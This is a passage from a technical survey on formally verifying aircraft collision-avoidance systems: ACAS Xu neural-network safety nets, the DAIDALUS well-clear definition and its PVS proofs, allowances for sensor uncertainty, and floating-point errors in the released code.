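A monitor can correct an advisory only if engineers have a proved test for it. A safety net uses the original table as its standard. It combines a neural network with a small table of the correct advisories for every case where the network disagrees with the original. A check module searches the small table first and uses the network only if the case isn't there.

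*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety net for the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. The inputs are divided into boxes whose corners are cut-points of the original table. A network passes in a box if every advisory it gives there is one the table also gives there. DeepPoly, a tool that calculates outer limits for a network's outputs, checked the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes that DeepPoly could not decide. Any box where the network failed went into the safety net.

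This proof covers every point in a box, including those between the cut-points. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give the same one. In the rest, the network may give any advisory the table gives in that box. It could therefore pass while advising a left turn at a point where the table would advise a right turn.

To make the calculation manageable, Damour and colleagues set $\tau$ to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This left 304,000 boxes. The full range of inputs has about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years to check at the same rate. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. But in the collision that Bak and Tran found with the prototype networks, the ownship flew at only 114 ft/s, a speed the proof does not cover.

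### Every cut-point of HCAS and VCAS

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published safety nets for HCAS, the simplified public system for turns, and VCAS, the one for climbs and descents. They trained the networks on every cut-point, then ran them at every cut-point and stored every error. The task was to memorize a finite table, so they didn't need the separate test data that engineers normally use to find out how a network handles new inputs.

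| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Cut-points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both safety nets would fit into a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare them with an ACAS X table, which needs 4 GiB or more, but HCAS and VCAS have far fewer cut-points than ACAS X. A fairer comparison is a plain list of the best advisory at each of their own cut-points. At one byte per advisory, the list would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better packing would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the VCAS list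 could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

For these reduced systems, the networks therefore save no memory compared with a simple list. They might save memory for the full ACAS Xu, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion cut-points per network, but only if they make few errors on a much more complicated table, which nobody has yet tested. HCAS also fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, and VCAS limits vertical rates to 6,000 ft/min, compared with 10,000 ft/min in the standard.

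The guarantee of perfect agreement applies only at the cut-points. In flight, the software moves each input to the nearest cut-point, whereas the original table interpolates between several. The HCAS cut-points for the intruder's bearing are 9° apart, so the software treats an intruder 9,000 ft away and 700 ft to one side of the ownship's course as straight ahead. The resulting advisory may differ from the interpolated one. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for the points between cut-points to future work.

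Rounding inputs to the nearest cut-point makes the system easier to analyze because it leaves a finite number of different inputs. Bak and Tran's backward search relies on this kind of rounding, so it could in principle be used to look for collisions in the closed loop of a safety net, whereas Christensen and colleagues check only single decisions.

### Unsafe advice from the original table

A safety net corrects the network whenever it differs from the table, even if the network is right. If a network trained on run 13 yet recommended CL1500 in the encounter with the interrupted climb, the safety net would treat this as an error and store DNC, which leads to an NMAC in the model. A monitor based on the safe regions would replace DNC with CL1500.

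Engineers could use the monitor to check the safety net's output. They could also correct the table first and then build the safety net from the corrected version. Either way, they need a standard of safety that does not come from the table.

Agreement with the table is still useful for certification. Damour and colleagues treat the ACAS Xu table as the requirement because it is part of the published standard. If a network gives the same advisories as the table, the applicant does not have to justify the collision avoidance logic again.

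### The European objectives for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with objectives for machine learning in aircraft. Christensen and colleagues claim that safety nets meet three of the most important ones by design:

| Objective | What the applicant must do | Argument for the safety net |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give a numerical limit on errors for new inputs | The error is zero at every cut-point |
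| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | The table is the requirement, and the check covers every cut-point |
| IMP-11 | Verify the model again once it is part of the system | The same check covers the network and the stored corrections together |

They list eight more objectives that the safety net meets at least in part: LM-09, LM-12, LM-13, LM-14, LM-16, IMP-09, IMP-10 and IMP-12. These concern performance, stability, robustness and the completeness of the verification.

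The argument for LM-04 would be strong if the cut-points were the only possible inputs, but an aircraft can be anywhere between them, and the zero error does not include the error from moving its position to the nearest cut-point. The argument for IMP-11 also depends on the hardware. Rounding can differ between computers, so the engineers would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, which is feasible because the list of inputs is finite.

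In June 2026, EASA proposed a new version of its concept paper that splits LM-04 into a limit calculated in advance and a verification afterward. Christensen and colleagues expect safety nets to satisfy the verification part, but acknowledge that statistical limits calculated in advance are still too loose for large networks.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, organize the evidence for ACAS Xu as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. They base it on a standard that a joint European and American working group is still preparing. Damour and colleagues had already included in their own assurance case the possible objection that agreement with a standardized table may not be sufficient evidence for a system as opaque as a neural network. To address it, they developed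 simulations comparing whole encounters flown with the safety net and with the original table.

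## DAIDALUS: the definition of well clear, conflict detection and maneuver guidance

The requirement for DAIDALUS is a formula that determines, from the positions and velocities of two aircraft, whether they are well clear of each other, whereas for ACAS Xu the score table can serve as the requirement. NASA's proofs are about this formula and the algorithms that apply it to the next few minutes of an encounter.

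The term "well clear" comes from the US rules of the air. A pilot who must give way may pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft only if well clear of it. The rules give no distance, because pilots judge it by eye. A remote pilot cannot do this, so in 2011 the US Department of Defense set up a research panel to recommend a numerical definition. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the National Airspace System* (Muñoz, Dutle and colleagues, 2016), the protected volume should be large enough that a drone does not trigger TCAS advisories in other aircraft, but small enough that drones do not disrupt traffic.

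### The formula and its thresholds

The definition that the panel recommended and RTCA adopted has a horizontal and a vertical condition. The aircraft are in violation when both conditions are true at the same time.

Let $r$ be the horizontal distance between the aircraft and $r_v$ their relative horizontal speed. As in the reduction to a head-on encounter for ACAS X, $n$ is the distance at which they will pass if neither turns, and $s$ is the distance still to travel to that point, so $r^2=s^2+n^2$. While the aircraft are converging, the remaining time is estimated by a quantity called modified tau:

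$$\tau_{mod}=\frac{r^2-D^2}{s\,r_v}.$$

If they are not converging, $\tau_{mod}$ is −1. With $h$ for the relative altitude and $t_{coa}$ for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (again −1 if they are not converging), a well-clear violation is

$$\big(r\le D\ \vee\ (n\le D\ \wedge\ 0\le\tau_{mod}\le T)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(|h|\le Z\ \vee\ 0\le t_{coa}\le C\big).$$

| Threshold | Name in the standard | Value |
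|---|---|---|
| $D$, distance now and at the closest approach | DMOD and HMD | 4,000 ft |
| $T$, modified time | TAUMOD | 35 s |
| $Z$, altitude difference | ZTHR | 450 ft |
| $C$, time to the same altitude | TCOA | 0 s |

Setting $C$ to zero switches off the vertical time condition, so the vertical part reduces to an altitude difference of 450 ft or less.

For example, an intruder at the same altitude is 24,000 ft ahead, flying straight at the ownship, and the aircraft are closing at 500 ft/s. Modified tau is then $(24{,}000^2-4{,}000^2)/(24{,}000\times500)\approx46.7$ seconds, so the aircraft are still well clear. If neither maneuvers, the encounter continues as follows:

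| Time | Distance | $\tau_{mod}$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24,000 ft | 46.7 s | Well clear |
| 11.3 s | 18,371 ft | 35 s | The violation begins |
| 40 s | 4,000 ft | 0 s | The distance condition takes over |
| 48 s | 0 ft | −1 | The aircraft meet |
| 56 s | 4,000 ft | −1 | The violation ends |

When the violation begins, the aircraft are still three nautical miles apart. For the next 29 seconds, the violation depends on a prediction that they will pass within 4,000 ft of each other. If one of them turns far enough to change that prediction, the violation ends at once, even though the aircraft are still getting closer.

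### Four ways to measure the remaining time

TCAS uses a formula of the same form with different thresholds. Its earlier versions used plain tau, the distance divided by the rate at which it is shrinking, because TCAS can measure both without knowing the intruder's exact course. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2014), in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS*, studied what happens to the well-clear definition when one exchanges the time measure and keeps everything else the same. They compared four measures:

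| Time measure | Violation begins in the head-on example | Size of the violation area in a crossing encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tau | 13.0 s | 5.7 square nautical miles |
| Time to closest approach | 13.0 s | 5.9 square nautical miles |
| Modified tau | 11.3 s | 6.1 square nautical miles |
| Time until the distance falls to $D$ | 5.0 s | 6.7 square nautical miles |

The areas come from their own example, with thresholds of one nautical mile and 30 seconds. They proved that the order is the same in every encounter and for every choice of thresholds. If the aircraft are converging, will pass within $D$ of each other, and are not yet that close, then with $k=\sqrt{D^2-n^2}$ the four measures are, from the last row of the table to the first,

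$$\frac{s-k}{r_v}\ \le\ \frac{s^2-k^2}{s\,r_v}\ \le\ \frac{s}{r_v}\ \le\ \frac{s^2+n^2}{s\,r_v}.$$

A time variable with smaller values reaches the threshold $T$ earlier, so the definition that uses it is more conservative and has a larger violation area. Modified tau gives a larger area than the time to closest approach, but a smaller one than the time until the distance falls to $D$.

### How PVS differs from KeYmaera X

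NASA did these proofs in PVS, which is both a prover and a language for writing mathematical definitions. PVS has no built-in notion of a hybrid program, but the well-clear theorems do not need one, because the position of an aircraft in straight flight is an ordinary function of time.

PVS has higher-order logic, which allows a theorem to cover every function of a certain kind. Muñoz and colleagues proved that any time measure that has the same value for both aircraft gives a symmetric definition of well clear, so they did not have to prove symmetry separately for each measure. *From Formal Requirements to Highly Assured Software for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) argues that simpler logics, which a computer can analyze automatically, cannot express the complex requirements of unmanned aircraft. With higher-order logic, people have to guide the proofs.

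The proofs also need nonlinear arithmetic. The NASA group wrote its own procedures for several kinds of nonlinear problems, whereas the ACAS X proofs relied on Mathematica. According to Muñoz and colleagues (2016), most of these procedures are formally verified and produce proofs that PVS can check.

### Properties that a usable definition needs

**Symmetry** means that the test for well clear gives the same result for both aircraft. Swapping the ownship and the intruder reverses the relative position and velocity, but $r$, $n$, $s$, $r_v$ and $|h|$ stay the same, and so does the result. Without symmetry, one pilot might see a violation and maneuver while the other saw no reason to. For example, if the protected zone were an ellipse stretched along each aircraft's course, an intruder ahead could be inside the ownship's ellipse while the ownship, off to the intruder's side, was outside the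 intruder's.

The second property, which Muñoz and colleagues call local convexity, is that straight flight produces at most one period of violation. This matters because a pilot who sees an alert disappear will assume that the conflict is over. With plain tau, that assumption can be wrong. In their example of a crossing encounter, the aircraft are in violation at 91 seconds, well clear at 98 seconds and in violation again at 105 seconds, although neither has maneuvered.

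The same thing can happen with the standard's thresholds. Suppose two aircraft have a relative speed of 300 ft/s and will pass 3,900 ft apart. Near the closest approach, the distance hardly shrinks, so plain tau starts to rise. Tau is below the 35-second threshold for about 23 seconds, then above it for three seconds. The aircraft then come within 4,000 ft of each other, and the distance condition causes a second violation that lasts six seconds.

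Modified tau avoids this gap because it equals $(s-k^2/s)/r_v$, which falls as $s$ shrinks and reaches zero when the distance is $D$. Once the time condition becomes true, it therefore stays true until the distance condition becomes true. In straight flight, the altitude difference is also below 450 ft for at most one period, so the horizontal and vertical conditions hold together for at most one period.

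**Inclusion of the TCAS volume** means that the drone's well-clear volume contains the volume in which TCAS would issue an advisory. The remote pilot then has a reason to act before TCAS tells an airliner's crew to climb or descend. Muñoz and colleagues proved that the inclusion holds if every well-clear threshold is larger than the corresponding TCAS threshold and the horizontal and vertical time thresholds are equal.

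The standard's values do not meet these conditions. TCAS has larger vertical thresholds at every altitude, and some of its horizontal thresholds are larger above 10,000 ft. Suppose TCAS has a time threshold of 25 seconds and an intruder is 1,250 ft above the ownship, approaching its altitude at 3,000 ft/min. The aircraft will be at the same altitude in 25 seconds, so TCAS issues an advisory if the horizontal conditions are also met. Under the standard, the aircraft remain well clear for another 16 seconds, until their altitudes differ by 450 ft. *Characterizing the Effects of a Vertical Time Threshold* (2015) examines this choice of vertical threshold. Muñoz and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable because the standard is mainly for drones below 10,000 ft and because DAIDALUS can give alerts based on larger volumes.

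Even when the well-clear volumes were larger, TCAS sometimes alerted first in flight tests. The theorem assumes that both systems use the same position and velocity data. But TCAS estimates motion from transponder replies, and if the estimate is poor, TCAS may ignore the predicted miss distance. It can then issue an advisory about an intruder that would pass well to one side.

Muñoz (2015), in the April 2015 talk *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, reports that NASA's formal methods group proposed these properties and that the panel treated them as necessary conditions for any definition of well clear. The properties helped the panel discard two of the three definitions it was considering, though it also considered operational requirements. The proofs influenced the requirement itself, whereas the ACAS X proofs came after the designers had computed a table. The inclusion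 property constrained only the form of the definition, since the panel then recommended thresholds for which the property can fail.

### Detecting a violation in advance

The detection algorithm takes the current positions and velocities and a lookahead period, and returns the time interval in which the aircraft will violate well clear. It finds the start and end of the interval by solving simple equations, rather than by stepping through the encounter second by second.

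It first calculates when the altitude difference will be small enough. It then looks for a horizontal violation within that period. The condition $\tau_{mod}\le T$ at a future time $t$ becomes a quadratic inequality once one inserts the aircraft's future positions:

$$r_v^2t^2+(T r_v^2-2s r_v)\,t+r^2-T s r_v-D^2\ \le\ 0.$$

In the head-on example, this is $250{,}000\,t^2-15{,}250{,}000\,t+140{,}000{,}000\le0$. The violation starts at the smaller root, 11.26 seconds, and ends when the distance grows to $D$ again, at $(s+k)/r_v=28{,}000/500=56$ seconds.

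If the intruder in this example starts 1,000 ft higher and descends at 1,200 ft/min, or 20 ft/s, the altitude difference is 450 ft or less from 27.5 to 72.5 seconds. This overlaps with the horizontal violation from 27.5 to 56 seconds, so DAIDALUS returns that interval. If there is no overlap within the lookahead period, the interval is empty.

The theorem is that the algorithm is correct and complete: the aircraft are in violation at a given time in the lookahead period if and only if that time lies in the returned interval. The algorithm therefore gives no false alarms and misses no violations, provided that both aircraft keep a constant velocity and their current positions and velocities are exact. The theorem also depends on local convexity. With plain tau, a violation can have a gap in it, and a single interval would either leave out part of the violation or include the gap, so no algorithm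 that returns one interval could satisfy the theorem.

### Finding the maneuvers that stay well clear

A remote pilot needs more than a warning to decide what to do, so the guidance algorithm tries many possible maneuvers and marks each as leading to a conflict or free of one. *DAIDALUS* (Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, 2015) describes the algorithm for ranges of ground track (the direction of flight over the ground), ground speed and vertical speed. When wind data is available, DAIDALUS uses heading and airspeed instead of ground track and ground speed. It can also compute altitude bands, using a climb or descent rate that the user specifies.

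For track, the algorithm starts with the ownship's current direction and works outward in steps of 1°, first to one side and then to the other:

1. It calculates where both aircraft will be when the ownship has turned that far, by default at 3° per second.
2. If they are in violation at that moment, it marks this direction and all those beyond it on that side, because the ownship would have to turn through the violation to reach them.
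3. Otherwise, it assumes that the ownship flies straight from there and calls the detection algorithm for the rest of the lookahead period. If this predicts a violation, it marks the step as a conflict.

The algorithm repeats this for every intruder and combines the marked ranges, so an unmarked direction is free of conflict with any intruder. Ground speed and vertical speed work the same way, in steps of 1 knot and 10 ft/min. PVS allows one general algorithm to cover all three because the algorithm takes the functions that describe the maneuver as inputs.

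Take the head-on example again, with both aircraft flying at 250 ft/s and a lookahead of 60 seconds. A turn of $\theta$ degrees at 3° per second takes $t=\theta/3$ seconds, and the aircraft will then pass at a distance of

$$n=(24{,}000-250t)\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

For 20° this is 3,878 ft and for 21° it is 4,055 ft. DAIDALUS therefore marks everything within about 21° on either side as a conflict. Neither a change of speed nor a climb or descent offers a solution:

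| Maneuver | Assumed motion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 3° per second | Conflict within about 21° of the current track, free beyond that |
| Change of ground speed | 2 m/s² (6.6 ft/s²) | Conflict at every speed, because slowing down only delays the violation |
| Climb or descent | 2 m/s² | Conflict at every vertical speed, because the ownship gains at most 416 ft before the horizontal violation begins |

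A band that contains the ownship's current course is corrective, which means the pilot must maneuver to stay well clear. A preventive band lies to one side and shows where the pilot should not turn. If the intruder in the example were 6,000 ft to the right, flying straight on would be safe, but an immediate change of direction of about 10° to 46° to the right would not.

The theorem for track bands is that DAIDALUS marks a step as a conflict exactly when that maneuver would cause a violation with at least one aircraft within the lookahead period. The theorem assumes that the ownship starts to turn immediately, turns at a constant rate and then flies straight, and that every intruder keeps its velocity. For the other bands, the assumption is constant acceleration instead of a constant turn rate.

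These assumptions matter most near the edge of a band. After the turn of 21°, the predicted miss distance exceeds the threshold by only 55 ft. If the intruder then turned by 1° toward the ownship's new path, the miss distance would shrink by about 180 ft and the aircraft would be in conflict. DAIDALUS would calculate new bands from the next position report, but the theorem covers each calculation separately, so it does not establish that a pilot who always chooses a conflict-free direction will stay well clear of an intruder that keeps maneuvering. The ACAS X theorems do cover a whole series of advisories, under their own assumptions about the intruder.

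According to NASA, version 2 of DAIDALUS can also suggest a single maneuver, normally the conflict-free one closest to the current course. In the example, this would be a turn of about 21°. It can calculate how long the pilot can wait before no maneuver of a given kind will avoid a violation. For a turn at 3° per second, the pilot in the example could wait about five seconds.

### Recovering when a violation is unavoidable

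Less agile aircraft run out of conflict-free maneuvers sooner. In the same encounter, an ownship that turns at 1.5° per second loses well clear after 12.4 seconds, when it has turned about 19° and the predicted miss distance is still only 3,400 ft. DAIDALUS then marks every direction as a conflict. If the pilot had started to turn four seconds earlier, when the intruder was 26,000 ft away, a 21° turn would again have been enough to stay well clear.

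When the bands cover every possible maneuver, DAIDALUS searches for the earliest time $t$ at which some maneuver makes the aircraft well clear again and keeps them well clear for the rest of the lookahead period. In the example, this happens after about 15.2 seconds, when the ownship has turned 23° and the predicted miss distance reaches 4,000 ft. The violation lasts about three seconds, and the aircraft are still 16,500 ft apart when it ends. DAIDALUS shows the directions from that heading outward as recovery bands.

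To keep the aircraft from coming dangerously close before time $t$, the algorithm accepts a recovery maneuver only if it avoids a smaller cylinder around the other aircraft. The cylinder's default size in 2015 came from the TCAS thresholds. Under the same motion assumptions as for the bands, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) guarantee that a pilot who flies a recovery maneuver regains well clear at the calculated time and does not enter the cylinder before then.

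When no maneuver avoids the cylinder, the 2015 algorithm marks every maneuver as a conflict and gives no guidance. Version 2 can instead shrink the cylinder step by step and search again until it finds a maneuver or reaches the size of the NMAC volume. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a radius of 4,000 ft would become 3,200 ft, then 2,560 ft. The guarantee still applies, but to the smaller cylinder, whose size DAIDALUS reports along with the maneuver. If no maneuver avoids even the NMAC volume, DAIDALUS gives no recovery bands.

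### Grading the threat

The alerting algorithm gives each intruder a numeric threat level. It calls the detection algorithm several times, with volumes of different sizes, and returns the most severe level whose violation is close enough in time. Muñoz (2015) showed the following settings in the March version of the talk *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, all with a modified time of 35 seconds. The last column applies them to a head-on intruder closing at 500 ft/s.

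| Level | Horizontal threshold | Vertical threshold | Alert if the violation is less than | Alert begins at a distance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 nautical miles | 1,200 ft | 85 s away | 63,900 ft |
| 2 | 1.0 nautical mile | 700 ft | 75 s away | 56,900 ft |
| 3 | 0.75 nautical miles | 450 ft | 75 s away | 56,100 ft |
| 4 | 0.75 nautical miles | 450 ft | 25 s away | 31,100 ft |

In a direct head-on encounter, level 2 lasts less than two seconds. But an intruder that will pass 600 ft above the ownship or 5,000 ft to one side reaches level 2 and never level 3, so the pilot knows to watch it but doesn't have to avoid it.

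An alternative scheme based the alert level on the type of band that an intruder caused: none, preventive, corrective or recovery. Version 2 uses volumes, with three levels for the current standard: preventive, corrective and warning.

The detection theorem guarantees that the predicted violation time for each volume is exact if both aircraft fly straight. Muñoz and colleagues gave no separate theorem for the alerting function because its detailed specification was still in development in 2015. Another theorem shows that if one increases any of the thresholds, every violation of the old volume is also a violation of the new one. An alert based on a larger volume therefore cannot miss a violation of the standard volume within the same alerting time.

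The alerts based on enlarged volumes behaved in ways the engineers had not expected. Muñoz and Narkawicz (2016) used formal analysis to explain and correct this behavior in *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft*, and RTCA adopted the resulting recommendation.

### Allowing for errors in position and velocity

Sensors never measure positions and velocities exactly. At first, engineers allowed for this by using larger volumes for every aircraft, however good the data were. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018) added two methods that use the sensors' error estimates.

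The first method calculates the largest error to allow for. A sensor typically reports standard deviations for position and velocity, which define an ellipse around the measured value. DAIDALUS takes the longest radius of the ellipse, multiplies it by a chosen number of standard deviations, and adds the results for the two aircraft. For example, if the standard deviation is 20 ft for the ownship's position and 130 ft for the intruder's, and the chosen number is two, the total is 300 ft.

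According to the theorem, DAIDALUS reports every true violation if the true relative position and velocity are within these limits and both aircraft fly straight. Suppose the limits in the head-on example are 300 ft and 10 ft/s. The aircraft could then actually be 23,700 ft apart and closing at 510 ft/s, so the violation could begin after 9.8 seconds instead of 11.3. It could also last until 57.8 seconds, so the interval that DAIDALUS returns has to include at least the period from 9.8 to 57.8 seconds.

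The theorem holds in only one direction, so DAIDALUS may also report a violation that will not happen. For example, an intruder that should pass 4,300 ft to one side is well clear according to the measurements. But the position error could bring it 300 ft closer, and a sideways velocity error of 10 ft/s could bring it another 480 ft closer over 48 seconds, so DAIDALUS must treat it as a possible violation.

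Because velocity errors grow with time in this way, a constant allowance would cause many alerts about distant aircraft. Narkawicz and colleagues therefore allow for fewer standard deviations of horizontal velocity when the aircraft are far apart and gradually increase the number as the aircraft approach each other. This makes the alerts more useful, but the theorem's condition is harder to meet at long range because more of the true velocities fall outside the limits.

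The proof does not cover how often the errors stay within the limits. If an aircraft's horizontal position error has the same Gaussian distribution in all directions, the true position lies within two standard deviations of the measured position about 86% of the time. Engineers have to choose the number of standard deviations by testing how it affects the timing of alerts.

The second method starts from a probability. Engineers choose a threshold such as 5%, and DAIDALUS warns of a violation whenever its probability might be higher. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. It gives the multiplier

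$$c(p)=\sqrt{\tfrac1p-1},$$

for which the chance that a value lies at least $c(p)$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $2p$. For $p=5\%$, the multiplier is 4.36 and the chance is at most 10%. If the errors were known to be Gaussian, 1.64 standard deviations would be enough. Not having to assume a particular distribution therefore makes the allowance more than twice as large, which leads to more unnecessary alerts.

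The theorem for this method is that the returned interval contains every time at which the probability of a true violation exceeds the threshold. Both aircraft must again fly straight, and a fixed matrix must convert the horizontal position error into the horizontal velocity error. The second assumption is less natural, and Narkawicz and colleagues describe it as a simplification. They expected to keep only one of the two methods in operational use, and planned to examine the probability method if the ellipses caused problems.

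PVS has checked the theorems for both methods. As of 2018, however, engineers had translated the algorithms into code by hand and had not yet compared that code with the PVS versions.

### Different volumes for different aircraft

The first version of DAIDALUS applied one set of volumes and alerting times to all traffic. That is impractical near an airport, where aircraft routinely fly closer together than they do en route. Version 2 can hold several such sets, called alerters, and switch between them during a flight.

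The ownship can choose one alerter for all intruders, for example when it enters the airspace around an airport. Or it can choose one for each intruder, such as a large volume for airliners and a smaller one for slow, light aircraft. In the second case, the guidance algorithm has to combine bands calculated with different volumes. Narkawicz and colleagues therefore added a single setting that determines which type of band triggers the search for recovery maneuvers.

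The theorems about uncertainty do not cover this switching. The detection theorem holds for any thresholds, so it applies to each intruder with whichever alerter is in use. But symmetry holds only if both aircraft use the same thresholds. If one drone has switched to its airport alerter and another still uses the larger volume, the first drone's system may report that the two are well clear while the second drone's pilot sees a violation. Switching during an encounter can also break the guarantee of a single violation period, because an alert could disappear when the ownship enters the airport's airspace and return when it leaves, even if neither aircraft changes course.

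## From the PVS proofs to the software and the RTCA standard

The theorems about DAIDALUS concern algorithms written in PVS, where every number is exact. Dutle (2024) explains in *Formal Methods in the Field Air* that this PVS model exists only to verify the core algorithms and that users get separate programs in Java and C++. NASA's programmers translated the algorithms by hand, and these programs round their numbers. The translation or the arithmetic could therefore introduce errors that the theorems would not reveal.

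### How rounding can reverse a verdict

Like the neural networks, the DAIDALUS code uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The gaps between neighboring numbers therefore grow as the numbers get larger, as *Improving the Safety of Numerical Programs* (Ferreira, 2023) describes. In the 32-bit format, the gap near ten million is 1.

Suppose an intruder at the ownship's altitude will be 2,399.9988 ft east and 3,200.001 ft north of it at the closest approach. The distance will be 4,000.00008 ft, just above the well-clear threshold of 4,000 ft. A program can check this by comparing squares:

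| | Exact | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| East distance squared | 5,759,994.24 | 5,759,994 |
| North distance squared | 10,240,006.40 | 10,240,006 |
| Sum | 16,000,000.64 | 16,000,000 |
| Threshold squared | 16,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Within 4,000 ft? | No | Yes |

In exact arithmetic, the aircraft stay well clear throughout, but with rounding, the program reports a violation that begins 35 seconds before the closest approach, when modified tau reaches its threshold.

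DAIDALUS uses 64-bit numbers, which are spaced about 500 million times more closely than 32-bit numbers. The same thing would happen only if the miss distance were within about a trillionth of a foot of the threshold. A tiny error can still have a large effect if it makes the program take the wrong branch, as happened in DAIDALUS, even though no pilot needs such accuracy and sensor errors are far larger.

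### Errors in the released code

In March 2017, according to NASA's *Releases* (2019), programmers corrected an error in the maneuver bands. A 180° turn to the left and a 180° turn to the right end in the same direction, but because of a numerical error the code did not treat 180° and −180° as equal, so it could mark this direction as free of conflict when it was not. The theorem about the bands rules this out for the PVS algorithm, but the code did not behave like the algorithm here. The jump between 180° and −180° probably also caused one of the ACAS Xu collisions described earlier.

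The release notes describe several other corrections:

- In 2016, programmers replaced exact equality with "almost equality" in the guidance code to reduce numerical problems at the edge of the well-clear volume.
- In 2017, they fixed a unit-conversion error that affected only programs built with Microsoft's C++ compiler. A user had reported it.
- In 2019, they fixed a rounding error that sometimes added a band of zero length, which could make a recovery band slightly larger than necessary.
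- The code sometimes suggested a turn of more than 180° in one direction. They fixed a fault of this kind in 2016 and another in 2019.

The code also has to account for the Earth's curvature, because the core algorithms use flat coordinates while aircraft report latitude and longitude. DAIDALUS projects the positions onto a plane that touches the Earth below the ownship. Since 2017 it has done this before calculating future positions, which makes the bands much faster to compute. NASA warns that the projected positions may not be precise enough for lookahead periods of more than five minutes, a limitation that even a perfect translation of the PVS algorithm would have.

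### Running the model and the code on the same inputs

NASA's main method for finding such errors is to compare the outputs of the PVS model with those of the code. *Software Validation via Model Animation* (Dutle, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this on Stratway, a NASA program for air traffic research. The tool PVSio evaluates the PVS functions for particular inputs. It converts each input to an exact fraction but must approximate square roots and trigonometric functions, in this case to within $10^{-15}$. Dutle and colleagues chose inputs at random, on a grid, and by a mix of the two. They counted a test as failed if the outputs differed by more than $10^{-8}$. Fewer than 0.01% of the tests failed, mostly in a function that calculates turns.

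*The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes a three-step method. Engineers prove the algorithm correct in PVS, write code with the same functions and inputs, then run both on difficult cases and compare the results. NASA used MINERVA for DAIDALUS, but the published example is PolyCARP, a program that determines whether an aircraft is inside a permitted area. The tests checked 200 points against each of 500 polygons, and many of the points were on or near an edge or corner.

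Tests against the PVS algorithms revealed four errors in the PolyCARP code. In the first, a loop stopped before examining the last edge of the polygon. For an aircraft close to that edge, the PVS algorithm suggested a recovery point 1.9 m away, while the Java program suggested one 696 m away. The second was a similar loop error in the C++ version. In the third, the program returned the wrong variable, and in the fourth, it used the wrong vector in a geometric test. None of the errors came from rounding. After the corrections, the test ran for almost 19 hours and found no differences.

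The method works well for translation errors because they usually affect many inputs. It is less reliable for rounding errors in yes-or-no answers, which may affect only inputs extremely close to a threshold. Random tests will almost never include these inputs, so engineers have to construct them deliberately.

Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues report in *ICAROUS* that NASA had checked DAIDALUS's Java and C++ code against the models on "a battery of stressing case scenarios". They published this in 2016, several months before NASA corrected the error at 180°, so these tests had apparently missed it. Narkawicz and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not aim to prove the code fully correct.

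### Calculating the largest possible rounding error

Covering every input requires a limit on the rounding error, which NASA's tool PRECiSA calculates. PRECiSA first builds a formula for the largest error that each operation could add. A second tool, Kodiak, then finds the maximum of this formula over the permitted input ranges. Finally, PRECiSA produces a proof of the limit, and PVS can check this proof automatically.

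Ferreira applies this to the time until the closest approach. If every component of the relative position and velocity lies between 1 and 1,000, the result is accurate to within $9.11\times10^{-7}$. With distances in meters and speeds in meters per second, the error is less than a millionth of a second.

Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, give a similar limit for modified tau, about $10^{-14}$, with all inputs between 1 and 2. That example illustrates the method but has little bearing on real encounters, because with these inputs the aircraft are always moving apart and modified tau is −1.

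PRECiSA grew out of NASA's work on Compact Position Reporting, the method aircraft use to compress the positions they broadcast. NASA found that the requirements for this method were wrong and that a receiver could place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. Even a perfect DAIDALUS would give useless guidance about an intruder whose position was that far off.

### Code that gives a warning near a threshold

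A limit on the rounding error does not prevent a program from taking the wrong branch. PRECiSA can therefore generate C code that reports when this might happen. In the earlier example, the program has to decide whether $x^2+y^2-D^2$ is zero or less. For distances of this size, the total rounding error in the 32-bit format is less than 3, including the error in the stored inputs. The generated code would then use two stricter tests:

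| Computed value | Result |
|---|---|
| Below −3 | Within 4,000 ft |
| Above 3 | Not within 4,000 ft |
| From −3 to 3 | Warning |

The computed value in the example is 0, so the program gives a warning instead of a wrong answer. A margin of 3 corresponds to about 0.0004 ft on either side of the threshold. Some warnings are unnecessary because the actual error is usually smaller than the limit, but the code always gives a warning when rounding changes the branch. The program that receives the warning must handle it, and a cautious option would be to treat it as a violation.

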